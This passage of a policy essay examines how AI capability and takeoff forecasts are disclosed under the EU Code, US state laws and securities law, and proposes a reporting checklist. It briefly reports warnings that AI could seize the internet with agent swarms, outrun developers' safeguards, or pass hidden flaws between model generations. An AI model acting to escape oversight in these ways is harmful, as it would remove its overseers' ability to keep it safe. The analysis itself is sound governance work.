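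The final text replaces "best effort" with "reasonably foresee". "Best effort" describes how hard a company must try, which an outsider can hardly judge. The new wording could in principle expose a company whose own staff expected a dangerous model within months while its framework gave a date years away. "Best efforts" remains only in Measure 3.5, under which companies use best efforts to gather information for their timeline estimates by monitoring models already on the market.

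By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the timeline clause. Many of the 29 have no model in the systemic-risk category, so the clause doesn't affect them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have one. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can show compliance in another way, which need not include a forecast.

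### What the public can see

The AI Office receives the whole framework, but the public may get only a summary. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish one "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The date when a company expects the next big advance in its models' hacking ability could easily fall under both exceptions, and readers of the summary might not learn that the full version contains a date.

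No company appears to have published an estimate in the form the clause describes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight developers' policies with the Code in November 2025 and listed safety frameworks from five of them. OpenAI's version dated from April and Anthropic's from May, before the Code was final. Meta, which didn't sign the Code, published its framework four days after the Code came out. xAI published its framework in August and Google DeepMind in September.

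In its statement about signing, Anthropic said the frameworks would describe how companies assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company can describe these processes in detail without revealing when it expects to need them.

Developers have sometimes made looser predictions about their own tiers. In June 2025, before the Code was final, OpenAI wrote that it expected "upcoming" models to reach the "High" level for biology in its safety framework. The next month, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached that level. The prediction was right and named a defined tier, but it gave no date, range or probability, so it would have been almost as hard to fault if the model had arrived two years later.

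Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that in six to 12 months AI could be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet. That range fits the clause better than "upcoming" does. However, the warning was about AI in general, not Anthropic's next model, and "could" might mean a 5% chance or a 60% one. It also isn't tied to a tier, so people could disagree in September 2027 about whether it had come true.

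Companies can make the forecast the clause requires. METR's template refers them to four papers on predicting dangerous capabilities, including a 2024 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers published experts' forecasts of when AI would acquire such capabilities.

### What the Commission can do about a missing estimate

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its powers include requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

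Because the Code is voluntary, omitting the estimate isn't an offence in itself. A signatory that omitted it would weaken its claim to have met the Act's requirements through the Code, and the Commission could then formally request the information. The Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to such a request. The Commission does not appear to have announced any action over a missing or careless timeline estimate.

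In a statement published with the final text, the chairs who led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit staffed with technical experts. Such a unit could check the companies' estimates by comparing each date with what happened, as the British budget forecasters do with their own forecasts. The Code doesn't require anyone to make that comparison, although companies should consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they decide how large a safety margin to leave.

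In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the taskforce discussed how information about how people use models could support monitoring and risk assessment. Signatories are supposed to use the same information for their timeline estimates.

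### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported the law and published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet it. Developers must also explain the thresholds they use to decide whether a model is dangerous, report on each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally. These duties concern existing models, so a developer doesn't have to say when it expects to cross the next threshold.

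SB 53 could still affect a developer that volunteers a forecast. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publicly predicted no dangerous models before 2030 while its staff expected one next year might break the law. This gives companies a slight incentive not to publish forecasts, since staying silent would not violate the rule.

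New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, do not appear to require AI developers to forecast capabilities. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

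Companies that operate in both Europe and America may prefer to write one framework that covers all these rules. In a later version of its template, METR (2025) marks which passages come from the EU Code and which from SB 53. A company that follows only the American rules can leave out the timeline estimates.

### Forecasts under American securities law

A company can sell shares to the American public without publishing forecasts, but its registration statement must describe material risks and any trends it knows about that are reasonably likely to affect its results. Many companies prefer not to add forecasts, because shareholders may sue if one turns out to be wrong.

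The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave companies some protection from these lawsuits. Its "safe harbour" covers statements that a company identifies as forward-looking and accompanies with "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could cause a different result. Even without such warnings, shareholders generally can't win unless they prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false or misleading.

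In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that a warning isn't meaningful if it presents as a possibility something the company knows has happened. Harman International, an electronics company, had warned that its stock of products might become obsolete, and shareholders alleged that much of it already was. An AI developer might lose its protection for the same reason if it warned investors that its progress "could" accelerate while its internal data showed that it already had.

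The 1995 law doesn't protect forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors know less about a company at that stage, and the sellers have more to gain from an optimistic forecast. Companies going public can still rely on older protections. Judges may dismiss a claim if specific warnings accompanied the forecast, and a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule protects forecasts made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. However, investors who sue over a materially false registration statement don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

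Securities law on statements of opinion comes close to requiring forecasters to disclose their reasons. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. If a company wrote that it believed its models would not automate AI research before 2030, investors could ask what work it had done to reach that belief and whether its own staff disagreed. The duty arises only if the company states the opinion.

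### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic lists the risk that AI's contribution to its research could make progress run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next and be hard to detect. The article also quotes Jay Ritter, an IPO expert, as saying that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

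In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. thezvi also thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If this reading is right, investors are buying shares in a company whose plan depends on a forecast about takeoff, but the filing doesn't give a date for it.

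On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) ("Anthropic warns that recursive AI self-improvement is close at hand"), a Chinese news report, covers the new passage at length. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice promptly that its research had sped up considerably, and that it might again notice only afterwards. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on internal estimates and what it expected of its next models. It added that no existing model had crossed the threshold, but that it was still evaluating the data.

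This is the most specific statement about future capabilities that any developer appears to have made in a legal document. The target is a defined threshold, and Anthropic said it based the estimate on unfinished models. But Anthropic wrote "may" and "imminently" instead of giving a probability and a range. It also gave no assumptions or figures that an investor could check, so the sentence would not satisfy the EU's clause.

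KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* ("Anthropic thinks Claude could soon improve itself... in part") describes the threshold as overall progress about twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without a major contribution from AI. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is close to that, but it includes every cause, and Lifland and colleagues put the effect of AI alone at about 1.7-fold. Both estimates are too uncertain for anyone outside Anthropic to tell whether the company has already crossed the threshold.

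The admission that past accelerations were noticed late may be more useful than the prediction. Forecasters rarely disclose this, and investors can take it into account when they read that no current model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic had both legal and commercial reasons to include the warning. A company that omits a risk can be sued if the risk materialises, whereas a warning that doesn't come true seldom does the company any harm. Sceptics quoted by IT之家 also point out that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that hinting at self-improving AI may attract buyers. Wall Street analysts have to disclose a stake in the shares they recommend, but readers of a prospectus already know that its purpose is to sell shares. Anthropic's statement could still be true, but these incentives make a cautious "may" in a list of risks poor evidence of how likely the company thinks the outcome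 is.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also wrote that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control. If Anthropic holds to this condition on its forecast, the threshold for accelerated progress could be close while fully automated research remains further away.

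The filing is much more exact about money. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", as part of about $450 billion in agreements over the next seven to ten years. These contracts show roughly how much computing the company expects to need, but not what it expects its AI to be able to do with it.

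### Goals and figures that companies publish voluntarily

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said the company might "totally fail", but thought the public should know. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

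A company can set a goal that it expects to miss, so a goal isn't a forecast. OpenAI could honestly announce a goal for March 2028 whether it thought its chance of success was 20% or 80%. Altman's announcement also didn't include a test for deciding when an AI counts as an intern, so OpenAI decided for itself that it had succeeded. To judge whether OpenAI meets the March 2028 goal, outsiders would at least need to know which parts of a researcher's job the AI must do, how well, and at what cost.

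Anthropic has been less definite about dates. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a sequence from chatbots to coding agents to today's autonomous agents, followed by a future stage, dated "20XX?", in which AI builds and trains its successors. The company thinks this stage "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" but isn't inevitable. KultureGeek later reported that Anthropic thought AI might automate research on a massive scale as early as 2027.

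Both companies have also published figures on how much of their research AI already does. OpenAI's figures appear in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Anthropic's appear in *When AI builds itself*, its registration statement, and a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

| Company's figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March | Research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and that agents completed unaided | OpenAI's estimate, for tasks its staff gave to agents |
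| Anthropic: 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Share of AI research and development that Claude led, under human supervision | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Anthropic: over 90% in September 2026 | Share of the company's code contributions that Claude wrote | Company's count of code |
| Anthropic: over 45 times the 2024 level | Code contributed per engineer per day, July to September 2026 | Company's count of code |
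| Anthropic: 8 times the 2021–2025 level | Code shipped per engineer per quarter, earlier in 2026 | Company's count of code |

The last two figures come from the same company in the same year, but they cover different months and use different baselines. A reader who saw both might think engineers' output had grown more than fivefold within months. Some of the difference may be real growth, but the change of baseline makes it impossible to say how much.

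Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, while METR found that the company's progress on benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as a year before. Neither figure measures how fast AI is improving. The comparisons cover different periods, but the periods don't differ by enough to explain the gap. Much of the extra code may be tests, experiments or tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and research also depends on computing power and on choosing good experiments. A forecaster who treated code as a measure of progress would predict a far faster takeoff than one who used METR's figure.

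The 26% is closer to what forecasters want to know, because it concerns who leads the work instead of who types the code. But Anthropic used its own models to rate how much its models had contributed, and any bias in those ratings could change from one generation of models to the next. Small rating errors can't explain an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months, though, so it is much more certain that the share rose than that it reached 26%.

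OpenAI's figure depends on which tasks its researchers give to agents. A success rate that doubles in seven months understates the improvement if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn which kinds of task agents can manage and stop offering the others. The average also covers kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

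Despite these problems, OpenAI's number is a useful check on forecasts based on METR's tests. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50% time horizon of no more than a few hours on that work. In February, METR's tests gave Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, a horizon of about 12 hours. The measures aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI's tasks come from real projects and METR's are self-contained with clear ways to score them. But the gap supports Naam's argument that the tasks AI can complete in real work are shorter than the tests suggest. Forecasters who extrapolate either number should say which one they used.

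Companies rarely say how they expect these shares to change, which leaves others to extrapolate. If the share of research that Claude led had kept growing at the rate Anthropic reported between February and August, it would have reached 100% by mid-November. On 2 November, Anthropic was still telling investors that none of its existing models had doubled the pace of its research.

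## What would a standard for AI forecasts contain?

Nobody appears to have written a complete reporting standard for AI forecasts, but most of the parts exist. Costa has proposed a minimum for forecasts based on test scores. J. Scott Armstrong, who studied forecasting methods, compiled principles for forecasters in every field. STREAM, the standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, shows how to draft a checklist that AI companies could realistically follow. EPIFORGE, the epidemiologists' checklist, provides 19 items to start from.

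### Existing lists

Costa's "forecast packet" has six parts, starting with the target and ending with a backtest protocol. Most of them are there because a test score depends not only on the AI model but also on the prompts and tools the testers provide, how much computing they allow, who or what grades the answers, and when they run the test. If testers double the computing budget between two measurements, the score may rise even though the model hasn't changed. A forecaster who plots both scores could mistake the increase for progress in the model.

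When a new version replaces a test, forecasters also need a "linking function", a rule for converting old scores into new ones. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, and found that the new test barely stretched the scale under one common rule but doubled it under another. Costa expects forecasters to say which rule they used, but not to find the perfect one.

The packet suits forecasters who extend a trend, but someone who runs an expert survey may have no test scores to describe. The packet also has no items for the author's interests, earlier forecasts or personal adjustments.

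Armstrong's *Standards and Practices for Forecasting* (2001) covers some of these gaps. Most of its 139 principles are about method, such as combining at least five forecasts, so they don't belong in a disclosure standard. Under the principles about reporting, forecasters should describe their assumptions, methods and possible biases, make their data easy to get, give intervals, and explain why they might be wrong. They should also record who changed a forecast, when and why.

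Armstrong rates the evidence for each principle, and for most of these it is only "common sense" or "received wisdom". One exception is explaining why a forecast might be wrong, which reduced but didn't eliminate overconfidence across 16 studies. But in Armstrong's procedure, colleagues argue against a forecast before it is final, so a paragraph of caveats added afterwards may not have the same effect. Armstrong also cites a 1990 study in which polling firms that explained their methods more fully made more accurate forecasts. Careful firms may do both, so this is weak evidence that disclosure improves accuracy.

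*STREAM (ChemBio)* started from an earlier checklist by one of its drafters. Three people extended the checklist separately and merged their drafts, and 23 outside experts, some from AI companies, commented on the result. Five people then scored two companies' reports with a near-final version to find items that readers interpreted differently. The epidemiologists' panel voted on which items were important but does not seem to have run a test like this.

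The drafters had four goals: companies shouldn't be able to comply without telling readers anything useful, they shouldn't have to do much extra work, they shouldn't have to publish dangerous or secret details, and scorers should rarely need to use their own judgement. To meet the first goal, the drafters replaced vague questions like "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answers. In a standard for AI forecasts, "Does the author give an 80% interval?" would be harder to evade than "Does the author discuss uncertainty?", which an author could satisfy with a sentence about how hard the future is to predict.

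STREAM has 28 criteria, most of which give half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a fuller one. One criterion requires a company to make a small AI forecast. At minimum, the company must say how much better its model might perform within three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For full credit, it must also explain this prediction and tentatively estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold.

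Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped write, to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published before it existed. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. One of the seven was a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion about the model's danger. AI forecasters may also neglect the equivalent statement, although it is one of the most useful items for readers.

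### Which epidemiology items carry over

Pollett and colleagues argue that a reporting guideline must be specific to its field to be useful, and EPIFORGE would need changes to cover AI forecasts. Seven of its 19 items work as written, nine need altering, and three depend on outcomes that are not yet known for distant milestones.

| EPIFORGE item | Carries over? | Version for AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
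| 1. Call the study a forecast | Altered | Say whether the date is a forecast, a projection or part of a scenario |
| 2. Purpose and target | Altered | Add the resolution criterion and who will apply it |
| 3. Full methods | As written | Same |
| 4. Prospective or retrospective | Altered | Give the date of the newest data the author had seen |
| 5. Origin of the data | As written | Same |
| 6. Data, or why they are missing | As written | Same |
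| 7. Data processing | As written | Same |
| 8. Model and assumptions | Altered | Include computing power, deliberate slowdowns and AI's help with research |
| 9. Code, or why it is missing | As written | Same |
| 10. Validation | Needs outcomes | Describe any backtest or write "none", and say how many models the author tried |
| 11. Measure of accuracy | Needs outcomes | Give one for predictions that resolve soon |
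| 12. Comparison with a simple model | Needs outcomes | Compare the dates, since nobody can compare the accuracy |
| 13. How far ahead, and why | Altered | Explain why the method should still work that far ahead |
| 14. Uncertainty | Altered | Give the median, an 80% interval and the probability of "never" |
| 15. Plain-language summary | As written | Same |
| 16. Time-stamped version | Altered | Require it, instead of encouraging it |
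| 17. Weaknesses | As written | Same |
| 18. Implications for public health | Altered | Name the decisions that the forecast should inform |
| 19. Other populations | Altered | Say whether test results carry over to real work, or from one company to others |

The most important change is to the target. Epidemiologists forecast things that somebody will count, such as hospital admissions, but "AGI" can't be observed until the forecaster defines it. Item 4 matters because AI forecasters often present a curve that closely fits past scores. If they chose the curve after seeing those scores, the fit doesn't count as a successful prediction.

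Time stamps matter more for AI forecasts because they often appear on web pages, which their authors can change without telling anyone, whereas a journal article has a publication date. In *We need Git for AI Timelines*, a forum contributor complains that forecasters' reasoning is scattered across newsletters, forum posts and social media threads. Git is software that programmers use to record every change to a file, so a public file in Git would show what a forecaster had written on any given day.

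Only parts of the three accuracy items can be applied to distant AI milestones, because these milestones, unlike weekly deaths, don't provide regular outcomes to score. Under item 10, epidemiologists should say how many models they considered. An AI forecaster who tried 12 curves and published one can say so immediately, and readers will trust a good fit less. For item 12, the forecaster can publish the date that a simple extrapolation gives. If the full model's date is five years earlier, readers will want to know which assumption accounts for the difference.

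### Items to add for AI

Forecasters who use test scores should describe the test conditions as well as the version number. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its earlier o1 model. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. The test's designers recommend a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A forecaster who had only OpenAI's figures might have concluded that progress had stopped. Tools and computing budgets can matter just as much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites research from 2023 in which tools or better prompts raised a model's scores to the level of a significantly larger model.

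Readers also need to know how much of a forecast is judgement. A single percentage would mislead them, because a date can come entirely from a computer program whose inputs are all guesses. It would be more useful to give the model's date next to the author's final date and say which inputs came from data and which the author chose. The AI Futures Project disclosed that in January 2026 Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than his model's, and his median for AGI was about 1.5 years earlier. Together, these adjustments shortened the gap between the two medians by about three years, so Lifland's view of takeoff relied more on judgement than either date suggested.

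The forecaster should say what would change the forecast, naming an observation, a date and a direction. A general promise to update on new evidence is not enough, because almost anyone would make it and it commits the forecaster to nothing. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar triggers for governments, which they say should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

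EPIFORGE doesn't cover conflicts of interest, but any standard for forecasts that people publish on their own websites should. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, lists them among the five things that anyone who tests AI should report at a minimum. A one-sentence disclosure is usually enough. Costa, for example, declares no external funding and no financial interest in the organisations whose AI systems the audit covers.

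Authors should list their earlier forecasts of the same target and state what each date refers to. The AI Futures Project's published history shows Kokotajlo's median falling from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Few forecasters have disclosed so much, but the targets vary. The 2030 entry was for the "point of no return", and a 2023 entry was for automating 99% of fully remote jobs. The two oldest medians are guesses based on the probability he gave for 2040.

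A forecaster who changes an assumption should also say whether the forecast has changed. Armstrong describes a British case in which the oil company Esso forecast that a new petrol station would sell 200,000 gallons a year, assuming the pumps would face the road. After a planning hearing, Esso had to hide the pumps from the road, but it used the same figure in its contract with Mardon, who was to run the station. Sales fell far short, Mardon went out of business, and the court decided that Esso had misrepresented the facts. Similarly, when the AI Futures Project decided that its dates assumed no deliberate slowdown, readers needed to know whether the dates had changed too.

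Finally, authors should disclose how they used AI. Sarma and colleagues say which models drafted their review, but forecasters should also say what the AI did, because an AI that supplies the probabilities affects the result more than one that drafts a summary. If a language model made the forecast, the author should give the date when its training data ended. Otherwise, a good result on past questions might mean only that the answers were in that data. The author should also name the model, because forecasts that rely on the same model aren't independent.

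### Extra items for takeoff

A takeoff forecast needs a start point and an end point, each defined as carefully as the event that a timeline forecast predicts. The forecaster must also say whether the forecast measures AI capabilities or economic output, since the same future can be a fast takeoff on Bostrom's scale and a slow one on Christiano's.

The author should also forecast the length of the takeoff directly, because readers can't work it out from two medians. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

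| Future | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| B | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
| C | 2034 | 2036 | 2 years |
| Median | 2030 | 2036 | 2 years |

A reader who subtracts one median date from the other gets six years, three times the median length.

Assumptions about computing power matter more after takeoff starts. If AI speeds up research but not the building of chip factories, progress may slow when researchers run short of chips for experiments. Lifland thought the takeoff in the model he adjusted in January 2026 was too slow because the model left out automated hardware research and the automation of the wider economy. An author should therefore list the kinds of work that AI speeds up in the forecast.

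Forecasters also need to state their policy assumptions for both ordinary progress and takeoff. Assuming "no deliberate slowdown" may be reasonable for the next year of ordinary progress, but it is less plausible during a takeoff, when governments and companies would have much stronger reasons to intervene.

### A worked example

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a forecaster asks when an AI system will first have a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, at an 80% success rate. The best system so far has a time horizon of 8 hours. All these values are illustrative.

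The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167 ÷ 8, or about 20.9. Four doublings multiply it by 16 and five by 32, so it needs about 4.4 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 20.9). The date depends on how long each one takes:

- If every doubling takes 7 months, the horizon reaches 167 hours after about 31 months, in June 2029.
- If every doubling takes 4 months, it gets there after about 18 months, in May 2028.
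- If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, it gets there after about 24 months, in November 2028.

In the last case, the four full doublings take 7, 5.95, 5.06 and 4.30 months, a total of 22.3 months, and the remaining 0.4 of a doubling takes about 1.5 more. After *n* doublings, the total is 7 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ) ÷ 0.15 months. Because 0.85ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the total never exceeds 7 ÷ 0.15, or 46.7 months. The horizon therefore becomes unlimited before month 47, in October 2030. The table shows how the forecasts diverge under the three assumptions.

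| Months from now | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 7 months, each later one 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26 hours | 64 hours | 28 hours |
| 24 | 86 hours | 512 hours | 174 hours |
| 40 | 420 hours | 8,200 hours | 32,000 hours |
| 46 | 760 hours | 23,000 hours | 590 million hours |
| 47 | 840 hours | 28,000 hours | Unlimited |

After a year, the steady 7-month trend gives a horizon of 26 hours and the accelerating one gives 28, a difference too small to detect given how wide METR's intervals are. By month 46, the steady trend gives less than half a year of work and the accelerating one about 300,000 years. Some forecasters would defend the accelerating curve, as AI 2027 defended its own. But a reader who sees only "November 2028" can't tell that the forecast also implies an unlimited horizon less than two years later.

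The invented forecaster gives the 4-month trend a 30% weight, the accelerating trend 40% and the steady 7-month trend 30%. The running total passes 50% at the accelerating trend, so the combined median is November 2028. The forecaster then adds six months because chips may be scarce, and publishes a median of May 2029. Only the starting horizon is a measurement. Past scores may have suggested the 7 and 4 months, but the forecaster chose the weights, the 15% and the extra six months. A completed checklist might look like this:

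| Item | The forecaster's entry | Where required |
|---|---|---|
| Target | First AI system with a time horizon of at least 167 hours at 80% success | Everywhere |
| Resolution | The testers' central estimate on version 2 of their test; void if they retire it first | Everywhere |
| Type of claim | Projection, assuming no deliberate slowdown | Everywhere |
| Dates | Forecast made on 1 December 2026, with scores up to 15 November | Everywhere |
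| Result | Median May 2029; 80% interval January 2028 to December 2035; 5% never | Everywhere |
| Method and judgement | Three trends with weights chosen by judgement give November 2028; six months added by judgement | Everywhere |
| What would change it | On 1 December 2027, a horizon above 45 hours would make the median earlier, and one below 20 hours later | Everywhere |
| Interests | Works for a charity that funds AI safety; owns no AI shares | Everywhere |
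| Earlier forecasts | March 2030, made in June 2026 for the same target | Everywhere |
| Use of AI | A language model checked the arithmetic but supplied no estimates | Everywhere |
| Test conditions | Tools, computing budget and number of attempts for each score | Policy models |
| Data and processing | All 14 scores in a public file; two others left out because the testers used different tools | Policy models |
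| Code | Public spreadsheet | Policy models |
| Models tried | Five trends; the two left out gave 2028 and 2031 | Policy models |
| Other assumptions | May 2028 with 4-month doublings; the accelerating trend becomes unlimited in October 2030 | Policy models |
| Simple comparison | June 2029 with steady 7-month doublings | Policy models |
| Backtest | None | Policy models |
| Weaknesses | Mostly software tasks, from one group of testers; real projects may be harder | Policy models |
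| Decisions | When employers should prepare to supervise month-long AI projects | Policy models |
| Outside checks | One reader has rerun the spreadsheet | Policy models |

The invented forecaster has no backtest and may enter "none" for that item. The checklist can't settle whether a 40% weight on the accelerating trend is far too high, but it does ensure that critics know the forecaster used that weight.

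### A short list for blog posts and a long one for policy

The ten items marked "Everywhere" would be a reasonable minimum for a blog post and take up less space than a long paragraph. Long lists have a poor record, as PLOS ONE found with its checklist for animal research. *Frontier Lag* includes a checklist for papers that test AI, with a core of three items for journals to require first. Its audit found only six papers that met the latest version of the checklist, even on claims of limited scope.

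A model that a government uses to plan budgets or security measures should meet all 20 items. The extra ten mostly help specialists rerun the calculation, which few readers of a blog post will want to do. ISED likewise recommends more disclosure for AI tests where the potential impact is greater, and warns that rigid rules may encourage people to game them.

Authors don't always know in advance how influential a forecast will be. A blog post can reach a minister a year later, by which time the author may have lost the data. Authors can protect themselves with little effort by keeping the spreadsheet and a note of the choices they made, even if they publish only the short list. Armstrong recommends such a record partly because a forecaster without one is easy to accuse of bias.

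The short list has to appear with the date. Under STREAM, a company gets no credit for information it published in a different document, because readers should have the evidence in one place. A similar rule would have helped readers of AI 2027, who had to look for the authors' medians in a footnote. Forecasters can't control what newspapers print, but they can put the median, the interval and the condition in the same sentence as the headline date, and on every graph people might share.

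Some policy forecasts will depend on data that a company won't publish. STREAM lets a company omit sensitive details of its tests if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body publicly confirms what it has seen. ISED similarly separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and developers. A forecaster with access to a company's internal records could publish the short list in full, give the records to such a body, and state in the public version which entries only that body has been able to check.

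## Should disclosure be voluntary, a condition of publication, or required by law?

People who agree on what an AI forecast should disclose may still disagree about who should have to disclose it. Some may prefer no standard until forecasting methods settle. Others would let forecasters and platforms adopt one voluntarily. A third group would have journals, funders and governments reject forecasts that omit the standard's items. A fourth would have the law require disclosure only from frontier developers. Few authors have written about disclosure rules for forecasts specifically, so many of the arguments come from wider debates about AI transparency and the use of probabilities in government.

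### The case for waiting

A disclosure standard fixes a list of items to report, but nobody yet knows which items help readers tell a good AI forecast from a bad one. Epidemiologists had many past forecasts to compare with real outbreaks. AI forecasters have no such record for the events that matter most because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, AGI is a one-time event that hasn't happened. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. They also compare the field to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't share standards for what counts as evidence.

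A list of disclosures written too early can also become outdated. In 2020 the best-known timelines model was based on estimates of computing power, so a standard written that year would probably have included them. By 2026 the leading developers had largely stopped publishing those figures. Forecasters had turned to time horizons, and that August the AI Futures Project shifted its emphasis again, to how much AI speeds up programmers.

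These are good reasons to keep a list short but weaker reasons to have no list, because the target, the date of the forecast and the range of uncertainty matter whatever method the author used. Costa argues that a standard "does not require waiting for perfect measurement", only that forecasters show where the evidence stops and extrapolation begins. Editors can also revise a standard, as they have revised CONSORT since 1996. And if powerful AI arrives within a few years, the outcomes that would show which items matter will come too late for the decisions the forecasts were supposed to inform. Sarma and colleagues themselves don't recommend waiting. They want clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties, documented data, and public code where feasible.

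### Voluntary norms

Forecasters could agree to publish a short list of facts with every forecast. This is the only arrangement that reaches the blogs, forums and personal websites where many influential AI forecasts appear, and it doesn't require new laws or editors' cooperation. Some forecasters already work this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project links to a public model and has each author assign weights to three forecasting methods. Platforms could make disclosure easier by adding fields for a forecaster's newest evidence and financial interests.

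Only careful forecasters will adopt a voluntary disclosure norm. Medical journals that only recommended or requested a reporting checklist usually saw small improvements at best. A norm could still give readers something specific to ask for, and if most forecasters state their interests, readers will notice when somebody doesn't.

Many AI forecasters are unpaid, and a checklist could take some of them longer than the forecast itself. If hobbyists stopped publishing, the field would lose people like titotal, who found errors in AI 2027, while well-funded think tanks carried on. Companies that report to investors face a similar problem, which their reporting standards address through materiality, the principle that a company should disclose only what matters to its readers' decisions. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide to reporting on AI, adds that smaller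 companies' disclosures may take a different form. Similarly, someone who guesses next year's longest time horizon should give readers a target and a range but need not publish cleaned data.

The drawback of a materiality standard is that the author decides what is material. A forecaster who feared, as Lifland did, that a warning about guesswork would put readers off could sincerely judge the warning immaterial. A short list that everyone completes, with "none" or "don't know" allowed, leaves less room for that judgment.

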